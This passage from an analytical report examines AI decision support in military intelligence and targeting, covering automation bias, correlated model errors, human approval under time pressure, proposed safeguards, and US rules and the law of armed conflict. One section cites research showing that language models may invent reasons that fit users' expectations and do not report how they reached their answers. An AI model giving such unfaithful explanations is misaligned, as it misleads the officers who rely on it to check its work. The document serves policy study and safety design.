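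AI would have been less likely to correct the overall belief that Iraq had weapons. Most Western analysts already assumed this, and they took missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding the weapons. A language model summarising their reports would probably have repeated their conclusion. Historians still dispute how much the decision to invade depended on the intelligence, so a correct assessment might not have prevented the war.

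In each of these cases, somebody in the organisation had information that should have weakened the false belief. AI could help here, because it is best at comparing large numbers of records. But software can compare only the records it has access to, and it did not have access to the note that might have saved the school at Minab.

### Bad officers with better tools

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts much of the objection. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating, describing a bad officer as one who doesn't tell colleagues how uncertain the data is. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what lies behind it.

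The Belgrade case supports the first half of her argument. The target package contained no cautionary language, so reviewers assumed that somebody had confirmed the location. The Wharton experiments, in which an unreliable chatbot made people more confident, give some support to the second half. AI also lets a careless officer write more poorly supported assessments, perhaps several in a day instead of one.

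A careful officer could use the same tools to look for reasons to doubt. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. He authorised his men to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. He thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Since all the reports he had heard agreed, the software would have needed information he lacked to find a contradiction, such as a reliable position for every Ranger on the ridge.

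### Measured comparisons

The US Air Force has run the most relevant recent experiments. In its third "DASH" exercise, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, software teams and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain produced courses of action, which are plans for tasks such as an airstrike or moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the plans from the best AI tools were viable and tactically valid. For people, the figure was 48%, and they typically took about 19 minutes. The organisers saw no hallucinations.

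Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) shows that the comparison, which sets the best tool against typical human performance, favours the software. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems under stress, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. The colonel in charge said that none of the tools was ready for operations.

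A bigger limitation is that the organisers supplied the facts, so the exercise tested only the plans. A plan to bomb a compound can be tactically valid even if the supposed launchers there are aid trucks.

An earlier exercise that summer had less impressive results. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, for example because they paired a heat-seeking weapon with a target under cloud. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) covers a May 2026 exercise that came closer to testing beliefs, because the tools also had to identify and categorise what was in the incoming data. One captain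 said his team could finish five or six tasks in the time one used to take. The analysis was still under way, and the article gives no error rates.

Intelligence reports are harder to score than plans. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, a 2026 review, describes a system whose citations were 96% accurate. If errors occur at random, a report with 25 citations from that system has about a 64% chance of containing at least one inaccurate one. None of the papers reviewed showed a language model fully meeting the standard for verified intelligence, which requires traceable claims, calibrated confidence, disclosure of disagreements between sources, and review by an analyst.

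A person normally makes the final decision, so how well people and AI perform together matters more than how well either performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly outside the military, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a task in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%.

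A staff that has no AI today would welcome a rise from 55% to 69%. The four points lost to human interference matter much less than the 14 gained. But the gain depends on the AI being good at that task. In the simulated decisions in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants' accuracy fell by about 20% when a robot gave them random advice. They were at least more reluctant to change their minds about people they had identified as civilian allies than about those they had identified as enemies.

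### When a lower error rate means more errors

If a staff proposes 50 targets a day and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes 2.5 mistakes a day. If it uses AI to propose 1,000 a day and gets only 1% wrong, it makes 10. The commander then receives four times as many mistakes, even though each target is five times less likely to be wrong. Because the staff now proposes 20 times as many targets, its error rate would have to fall to 0.25% to keep the number of mistakes at 2.5 a day.

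| | Targets a day | Error rate | Wrong targets a day | Wrong targets per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 5% | 2.5 | 50 |
| With AI | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 |

Which of the last two columns matters depends on how the commander uses the extra capacity. If she would have struck 1,000 targets without AI, over 20 days, then using AI means 40 fewer places are attacked by mistake. If she would have stopped at 50 targets without AI, using it means several more places are attacked by mistake.

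Recent wars suggest that when militaries can strike more targets, they do. Tenet said that the United States and its allies struck "many hundreds of targets" over 78 days in 1999. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Differences between the wars explain some of that increase, and a faster campaign might end sooner. But AI can give people more time for judgement only if commanders let them keep the time it saves. The captain in the Air Force exercise described the benefit as completing more tasks, though his team could also have spent the hour checking one task more carefully.

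### Why shared errors are more dangerous

AI can also lower the error rate while raising the risk of catastrophe. Suppose ten staffs each judge whether an enemy is about to attack, and a government goes to war if at least six of them say yes. If each staff raises a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least six will do so about three times in a million. Now suppose all ten rely on one model that raises a false alarm only 1% of the time. Each staff is wrong a fifth as often, but they are all wrong at the same time, so the chance of a mistaken war rises to one in 100, more than 3,000 times higher than before.

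Members of a real staff never form their beliefs fully independently, even without AI. Four of the Vincennes's crew thought the airliner was descending, and investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief separately. But the captain of the nearby USS Sides judged that the same aircraft was no threat, and two of his crew thought it was an Iranian pilgrim flight. If both ships had relied on the same program and it had labelled the aircraft an F-14, those doubts might never have arisen.

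Using models from different companies may reduce errors less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, they could therefore make fewer errors on average, but the remaining errors could be more alike.

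In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three models from different companies forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall in exact proportion. He cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, which would be dangerous in a system asked whether an enemy will attack. The human crowd was considerably more accurate than any of these GPT-4o-generation models, though newer ones may do better.

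Extra opinions add less information when their errors are correlated. A standard formula treats *N* forecasters as equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model had a correlation of about 0.68, which makes them equivalent to only 1.4 independent forecasters. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 3.6.

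These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common. Spiro measures error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had learned from entirely different sources. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that models may agree more than chance predicts simply because they all fail on the hard questions. Kim and colleagues' measure is less open to this objection because it counts only matching wrong answers, but models with nothing else in common could still choose the same wrong answer if it seems plausible.

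Some of the models' errors also overlap with people's. Spiro found that the models' errors by topic resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT. This is weak evidence because he covered only five topics, but it fits the expectation that a model given the 2002 intelligence on Iraq would also have believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

### The missing measurements

AI can outperform people at well-defined military tasks when the data is clean, and it could have exposed some of the contradictions that people missed in 1988, 1999 and 2003. The published evidence does not show whether commanders who use AI today hold more accurate beliefs because of it. That evidence gives more reason to worry about rare, shared errors than about the accuracy of the average report, although nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk of such errors.

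The most helpful evidence would be audited error rates for people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same cases. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* notes that no outside party has validated the claim that Lavender was right 90% of the time, and that the figure's denominator is unspecified. Even if the figure is correct, without a comparison we can't tell whether human analysts would have wrongly marked more people or fewer. An audit should also record the causes of errors, because 100 mistakes from one faulty model pose a much greater risk of catastrophe than 100 mistakes with different causes.

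Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could reveal a pattern earlier. CSET recommends that military units document flaws in AI systems and mistakes by their users, much as the services already do for accidents. The public learned of the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN, and leaks are a poor guide to how often something happens. A useful record would also include the times AI prevented an error, such as when software spotted the farmer before a strike. Armed forces may already keep some of these records in secret, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether AI is making war more or less prone to error.

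## Safeguards in analysis and command

Armed forces are using AI decision support systems without those measurements, so much depends on people catching the systems' errors. The usual safeguard is human approval, but Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a source familiar with military policy as saying there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent the deaths of civilians or friendly troops. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a September congressional hearing also doubted that human approval is enough.

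### What approval requires

Suppose a commander must decide whether to approve a strike that an AI system has proposed on a walled compound. To catch a mistake, she needs time to look at the evidence, some information that did not come from that system, and the competence to recognise that something is wrong. She also needs the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper.

An officer may have to formally approve targets without being able to review them properly. He may have 20 seconds for each target, see only the software's summary, not know which vehicles it tends to confuse, and work for a general who has promised 1,000 targets by morning. The log would record his approval in the same way as that of an officer who spent an afternoon studying the images.

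Reviewers need time, enough information to question a warning or a target, and protection from punishment when they do, and having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. An extra hour would not have helped a reviewer at Minab who could see only the outdated record. Stanislav Petrov knew enough to doubt the Soviet missile warning in 1983, but his superiors reprimanded him afterwards, and an officer who had heard about that might not follow his example.

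Counting refusals is an easy way to see whether reviewers are checking the targets that software proposes. If tests show that 10% of the proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers refuse only 1% of all proposals, they are catching at most a tenth of the software's mistakes. A higher refusal rate is less informative, because reviewers may be refusing valid targets.

### When proposals arrive faster than people can review them

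Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, argue that human approval will break down in high-intensity war however much commanders want it to work. They compare the approvers to two characters in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* who must wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt moves too fast, the women hide chocolates in their clothes and mouths. The supervisor sees that no unwrapped chocolates have got through and orders the belt to speed up.

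Suppose a system proposes 40 targets an hour and a proper review takes five minutes. One officer can review 12 an hour, so 224 are still unreviewed at the end of an eight-hour shift. To keep up, the officer would have to cut each review to 90 seconds.

Hill and Gerras expect officers in this position to improvise. Some will approve targets in bundles. If each target has a 2% chance of being wrong, a bundle of 40 has about a 55% chance of containing at least one mistake. Others will accept whatever the system recommends, or change its settings without permission. For example, an officer might switch the display from details to summaries and no longer see the line about families in the sheds.

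The officers may also deceive themselves. A person who believes in careful review but doesn't do it feels a discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. He can relieve it by changing what he does or what he believes. If he can't slow the work down, it is easier to decide that a glance counts as a review. His superiors then see no backlog and may raise the pace, as the supervisor does in the comedy.

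This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Hill and Gerras rely mostly on reasoning and on the Israeli officers' descriptions of Lavender. They also mention research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants as less human, for instance less capable of complex thought, when told that an algorithm rather than a human analyst had selected them. Approvers might see people that software marks as targets the same way, although hiring is a very different task.

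Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to kill without human intervention are probably inevitable. They add that a machine sensitive to risks to people might choose more compassionately than a person advised by AI. But removing the human approver would not correct a false belief. A machine that took its targets from the official database would still have struck the school at Minab.

Their argument is most convincing when the enemy sets the pace, as in defence against incoming missiles. The United States largely set its own deadline at Minab, and no public account explains why troops had to board the Chinese ship so soon. In cases like these, commanders can slow the pace. A headquarters that wants 40 properly reviewed targets an hour needs four reviewers, and if it has only one, it should accept 12 targets an hour.

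*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends matching the speed and number of decisions to the risk and to the quality of the tools and procedures. It also gives an example of how easily an organisation can abandon such restraint. According to reporting it cites, Israel's targeting systems operated under extensive oversight before October 2023. A source said of the period afterwards, "We didn't go through them one by one."

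### Labels and links to the original source

Labels on AI-made content are meant to prevent a repeat of the ship case, in which the standard format of an intelligence report hid a chatbot's inference. The label "AI-assisted" alone would probably achieve little, since the Wharton participants knew they were consulting an AI, and the West Point cadets treated advice from an AI much like advice from a person.

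However, the cadets did pay attention to whether an adviser had been extensively tested. A label might therefore be more useful if it described the system's record on the task, as in "chatbot inference, no test results for cargo". It should also apply to individual sentences. Otherwise, a report that an officer wrote and then tidied up with AI would carry the same warning as one whose central claim came from a chatbot. Once most reports carry the warning, readers will probably ignore it.

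A link to the original source lets a reader check a claim. An officer who reads "enrichment components aboard" could open the manifest and find "vacuum pumps, 12 units". Links would help most against fabricated claims and lost caveats. They would help less when the source is old or forged, because the claim could still match it.

The main drawback of linking to sources is that checking them takes time, and some readers will lack the clearance to open them. An organisation that adds links should also record how often readers open them, because a link that nobody opens only makes a report look better supported. Heng, writing about decisions to use military force, suggests that internal audit trails can help people keep their skills as they rely more on AI.

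### Second sources and second machines

A second source is a safeguard only if it has a different origin from the first. Staff could check this by tracing each report back to its original evidence. The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence for this safeguard, since officers found that both were false by checking the sensors directly.

Waiting for a second source also has risks. In the earlier example of 10,000 ships, requiring two independent reports before boarding would spare 470 innocent ships but let half of the flagged guilty ships go. A navy can at least watch a suspicious ship while it looks for more evidence, but a president who hears that missiles are approaching may have no time to wait.

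A headquarters short of analysts may instead use a second AI system to check the first. Suppose the first makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 assessments, and the second catches 80% of the mistakes it does not make itself. If the systems share no mistakes, 20 get through. If they share 60, the second system approves all 60 and misses eight of the other 40, so 68 get through, although the staff may still believe that only 20 did.

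Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers, which lets researchers measure how many mistakes the judges share. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges, so the ten provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

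Choosing a different kind of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how well language models and "decision models", another type of AI judge, grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when the researchers told them to watch for details that it might misread. The study covered only two decision models, and disagreement among the human graders may explain some of the apparent errors.

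Models from different companies make similar mistakes, and Spiro suggests this is because their training data overlaps, developers refine them with similar human ratings, and they share a basic design. Buying a second system from another company might change none of these.

The amount of overlap may be different in intelligence work than in grading answers. But armed forces could do as Hossain and colleagues recommend and use a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. Exercises with known targets could supply the examples. It may also help to give the second system a narrower job, such as checking whether a cited document contains the stated fact. That would expose an invented line in a manifest, but not a mistaken inference about what the pumps are for.

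### Confidence, dates and explanations on the screen

A display can show how uncertain a claim is, but the wording matters. Probasco and colleagues contrast "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. The second version gives the commander a reason to ask how many cases there were.

If unrest followed in 9 of 10 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. If it followed in 900 of 1,000, the range would be about 88% to 92%. Probasco and colleagues note that there have been hundreds of uprisings at most, so a system will often rely on a small sample. The commander would still have to judge whether today's situation resembles the past cases.

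The display should also show when someone last observed each building. But a date alone is weak protection, since commanders reportedly disregarded the alerts about old information before the Minab strike.

A stronger safeguard would take a building off the target list until someone had examined a recent picture of it. Commanders would have fewer targets on the first day, and they would need a way to make exceptions for urgent threats. If the software recorded who made each exception and why, commanders would at least have to make exceptions deliberately.

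Little is known about how displays affect soldiers under pressure. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the Army psychologist Michael Hay calls for experiments on whether confidence scores, ranked lists and colour codes change soldiers' decisions. He writes that the Israeli targeting system Habsora, or the Gospel, already uses colours to indicate expected harm to civilians. A green light could easily reassure an officer more than the underlying estimate justifies.

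An AI's explanations can also mislead. Probasco and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues showing that language models may invent reasons that fit the user's expectations rather than report how they reached their answers. They also cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not improve the combined accuracy of people and AI.

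Explanations can increase analysts' trust in software without making the analysts more accurate. Suppose software correctly identifies 800 of 1,000 vehicles, and analysts get the right answer whenever they reject a wrong one. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the software's right answers and half of its wrong ones, so they are right about 740 vehicles. With explanations, they accept 90% of both and are still right about 740, but they accept 180 wrong answers instead of 100. If the additional 80 include aid trucks mislabeled as launchers, the explanations have made an attack on aid trucks more likely.

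An AI system's explanation is more useful when the analyst can check it. If the explanation is "the vehicle has the wheels of a launcher", he can look at the wheels in the photograph. He can do little more than repeat an explanation such as "the pattern of activity is consistent with a launch site".

### Recording a judgement first

Analysts who write down their own answers before seeing the machine's are less likely to adopt its answers without noticing that they have changed their minds. This guards against automation bias and preserves disagreements that the staff can investigate. Suppose analysts and software separately judge whether each of 1,000 vehicles is a launcher. If the analysts are right 70% of the time, the software is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 340 vehicles, including about 70 of the 100 that the software gets wrong.

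| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right | 630 | 70 |
| Analyst wrong | 270 | 30 |

The first analysts and the software disagree about 340 vehicles, including 70 of the 100 that the software got wrong. Senior analysts could examine only these vehicles, about a third of the total, and have a chance of catching most of the software's errors. If the first analysts had adopted the software's answers, there would be no disagreements to guide the search.

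Examining 340 vehicles for 20 minutes each would take about 113 hours, on top of the time for the first judgements. Commanders might therefore reserve this procedure for decisions that could kill many people or start a war. The procedure would also help less if the analysts and the software misread the same blurred photographs.

The experiments are consistent with this proposal but do not test it. The West Point cadets, who had to answer before seeing any advice, seldom adopted a wrong answer, while the Wharton participants, who could ask the chatbot first, often did. But the two experiments used different people and tasks, and neither compared answering before seeing advice with answering after.

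### Assigned dissent

Some false beliefs survive because everyone on the staff shares them, much as most Western analysts believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Assigned dissent gives one person the job of arguing against the staff's conclusion. That person might ask what the staff would expect to see at the compound if the vehicles were aid trucks, and whether anyone has looked for it. Heng argues that questioning groupthink matters even more as decision support systems spread.

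Automation may reduce discussion. Hay describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper ones. When the cues were wrong, the crews with automation followed them more often and talked less before deciding than the crews with paper. An assigned dissenter would force at least one conversation, though the experiments did not test this.

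The dissenter's role can become a formality. Colleagues may discount objections from someone whose job is to object, and a junior officer may soften them when speaking to a general. Including the strongest objection in the report would let the commander judge it. The dissenter should also look at the original evidence, because counterarguments from the staff's chatbot may have the same gaps as its earlier answers.

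### Limits on where a system may be used

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* makes five recommendations, which the same researchers develop further in a CSET brief, *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025). They advise commanders to set conditions for using a system, train and qualify its operators, and keep certifying the units that use it. They also want each unit to have an officer responsible for AI and to document incidents. All five recommendations concern people and organisations, because the researchers expect human decisions to remain necessary however much the technology improves.

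The researchers model their proposed limits on the US Navy's Close-in Weapon System, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft at short range. It can fire by itself, but crews turn on that setting only under strict conditions and by a known procedure. A commander could similarly permit image-recognition software in open desert, where tests support its use, but forbid its use for choosing targets in towns until it has passed tests there. The researchers add that she should be able to withdraw permission as conditions change.

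Limits address failures that occur when a system's inputs differ from its training data. Models that forecast shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic changed people's habits. A war can change habits at least as quickly. A system trained on ordinary peacetime streets might classify a crowd of families fleeing at night as a military movement.

It is easier to set limits on a tool with one function. The researchers mention software that calculates which areas are visible from a given point, whose results testers can compare with the actual terrain. They worry more about chatbots sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy", because users will try them on tasks for which nobody has tested them. An analyst who has used one successfully to summarise cables may see no reason not to ask it about a ship's cargo.

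A strict limit may keep a helpful system out of use. If the software that spotted the farmer in his field had been restricted to vehicles, US forces might have killed him. Commanders therefore need to compare a system's errors with those people would make doing the job without it.

### Training on wrong answers

Hay wants exercises at the Army's combat training centres to include AI that gives wrong answers, responds slowly or fails to respond, much as units practise with maps and compasses in case satellite navigation fails. Researchers could also vary sleep, stress and workload to find out when soldiers stop catching errors. Hay argues that the Army should learn the limits of the people who use AI, just as it sets limits for its machines.

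Lyell and Coiera's review and the Wharton experiment with feedback suggest that practice of this kind would reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. Training would also have to include cases where the machine was right and the soldier was wrong, or it might teach people to distrust every warning.

Instructors could continue the practice in daily work by planting known errors. One planted error a day would keep an analyst alert even if his software rarely made mistakes, and his unit could measure what share of the planted errors he catches. But the instructors would need a reliable way to remove the false items before they reached a commander, because one that got through could cause a false alarm like NORAD's in 1979.

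CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass examinations for an official qualification. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already has a training programme that qualifies and certifies AI users, which CSET calls an early leader. CSET also recommends assessing whole units frequently or even continuously, using records of how well their systems perform.

That would be hard to combine with Hegseth's aim of putting new models into service within 30 days of release. If a unit needed six weeks to test a model and retrain its staff, it might receive the next one before it had finished. It would then have to skip some upgrades or use models whose mistakes it had not yet learned to recognise.

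### Reporting near misses

A report about a mistake helps other units only if they can find it, so CSET's researchers propose a central collection of incident reports that operators and researchers can search. Each unit's AI officer would submit the initial report of an incident, as safety officers often do after an accident. An analyst about to ask a chatbot about cargo could then learn that it had confused pumps with enrichment equipment when another unit used it.

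The researchers also encourage armed forces to publish some reports, which could help other countries avoid the same mistake. They think openness might also help governments explain a failure that looks like aggression. For example, China would have more reason to believe that an American approach to one of its ships was an error if Washington had admitted similar errors before. Publication could also show an enemy how to fool a system, so some details would have to stay secret.

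Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, proposes reviewing where AI choices worked or failed and having independent boards investigate every AI-related failure. Investigating every failure is probably impractical when millions of people use these tools. A board could instead examine every error that nearly led to the use of force and a random sample of the rest.

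People will report their mistakes only if doing so doesn't ruin their careers. An analyst who expects punishment can correct a bad report without telling anyone. The AI officer also needs time for the work and some independence from the commander whose unit made the mistake. The vacancies in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division suggest that even the Pentagon's central office for this kind of work has struggled to hire or keep staff.

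### The Chinese ship

Several of these safeguards might have stopped the report about the Chinese ship before the planned boarding. If rules had barred chatbots from identifying weapons components, the analyst would have had to take the first question to an engineer. If the analyst had written down what the manifest seemed to show before consulting the chatbot, its answer might have looked odd, especially to someone trained to spot convincing mistakes. Comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, so a near-miss report might also have warned the analyst. In the intelligence report, a label on the sentence about nuclear components and a link to the manifest would have shown readers that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion. At headquarters, a requirement for a second source of different origin, or an officer assigned to argue that the cargo was ordinary, could have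 kept the aircraft on the ground. A date on the records would probably have made no difference, a confidence score would have helped only if it was well calibrated, and a second chatbot might have repeated the mistake. Human approval failed when the analyst sent the report and again when commanders began to act on it. It succeeded only after someone looked at the evidence, when aircraft were already in the air.

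## Military rules, law and agreements between states

Most official rules on military AI concern who may decide to use force, and few cover the information that person receives. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers armed systems that can carry out some functions by themselves and includes guidelines meant to make their failures rarer and less harmful.

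### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains the categories. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further human help. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can act by itself, but a person watches it and can stop it.

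All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no formal definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The original directive also did not require a human in the loop. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from before the 2023 revision, the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy.

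Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The deputy secretary can waive this review for an urgent military need. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver.

The directive provides no such review for a system that only informs a decision. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have paid these systems little attention because they wrongly assume that a system preserves human judgement if it influences the use of force but doesn't carry it out.

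If a drone picks a vehicle out of a convoy and fires at it, the drone is an autonomous weapon, and senior officials must have reviewed it. If software picks the same vehicle and an officer takes 20 seconds to approve a strike with an ordinary missile, a person has selected the target. The directive therefore does not require anyone to review the software, even if the officer's only information came from it.

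Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive. One named person would be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would have to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage, and the system would keep readable records of its reasoning. Military lawyers would review the system as they review a new weapon.

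Naming one accountable person might have helped at Minab, where Central Command and Palantir could each assume that the other was checking for old intelligence. Repeated review would have helped less, because the reviewers apparently relied on the same record. The proposed rules might not have applied to the chatbot in the Chinese ship case, because it answered a question about cargo and neither generated a target nor recommended lethal force.

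Extending the directive to every tool that informs a commander would require senior officials to review every program that summarises cables, which they can't do. A workable rule might instead require checks on any AI-made claim that a headquarters relies on in a plan to use force, whichever tool produced it.

### The update ordered in June

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that he told the armed forces in his memorandum to speed up their use of AI, but also to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command". No new version appears to have come out by early December. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive but need not do so in public, so an unpublished revision could exist.

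The Pentagon has also changed its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack. It approved the new version in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that a chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, a human initiates them in current practice. The latest public version dates from 2018.

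An officer who initiates an action has to find a reason for it, but one who only monitors has no reason to stop an action if the system's picture is wrong and nothing on the screen looks odd. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select targets by itself.

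Just Security's article recommends clearer definitions rather than a wholesale rewrite. It also observes that in the war with Iran, AI automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon fires, and it suggests that in future autonomy may not lie mainly in the weapon. That is a good reason for the update to cover decision support, whether or not it changes the definitions.

### What Congress has required and proposed

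The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its AI models, including those that inform decisions. A team under the chief digital and AI officer must write a standard framework by June 2027 and use it to assess all major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress set no minimum level of performance and that the deadlines may be too late for a field in which new models come out many times a year. A model that enters service this month could be obsolete before its assessment is due.

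A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department. This threshold will cover a general chatbot, but it could miss a specialised tool that 200 analysts use to judge whether China is preparing its missiles for launch. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have highly consequential uses but few users.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed further rules in its draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, but its draft also defines human judgement in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record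 the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much like the one CSET's researchers recommend.

Such records would have helped investigators at Minab find out what Maven contributed. They would be less useful to a commander before a strike unless someone had time to read them.

The draft would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a further ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out. Even her ban would not obviously cover AI that helps officials judge whether an attack has begun.

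These provisions were not yet law in early December. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders expected to release the final bill within days. If they have dropped the committee's text, its supporters may soon get another chance. The text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. A briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout* (2026), says Reed is in line to chair the committee when Democrats take control of the Senate in January.

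Congress has also held hearings, and on 16 September witnesses warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it, Oliverio reports. A new rule won't address this concern unless the Pentagon has enough people to carry it out.

The Pentagon may not have enough staff to carry out these rules. The Government Accountability Office's October audit found that most posts in the Responsible AI Division, which would put many of the rules into practice, were vacant in February. The Senate draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) describes another audit by the watchdog, which found that the Pentagon shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 with little regard for the effects, which it had no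 plans to assess.

### The legal duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict directly regulates a commander's belief that a target is military. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that belief. If they have doubts about a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school or a house, they must presume it is civilian.

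The Protocol also requires planners to take all feasible steps to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians. "Feasible" generally means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Planners must not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and they must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

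The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

These duties belong to the people who plan and decide, so a commander who gets a target from software still has to verify it. How much checking the law requires depends on the situation. For example, tests may show that a system is reliable in open desert but not in towns. A commander who then strikes a vehicle in a town based only on the system's identification, when she could have had a drone look at it first, has probably not done everything feasible. If the vehicle is in the desert and about to fire, the system's identification and a quick look at the image may be all she can get.

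The system's confidence score doesn't settle the legal question, because the law sets no percentage above which there is no longer doubt. The score also may not be the actual chance that the label is right, as with the aid truck that scored "launcher, 85%".

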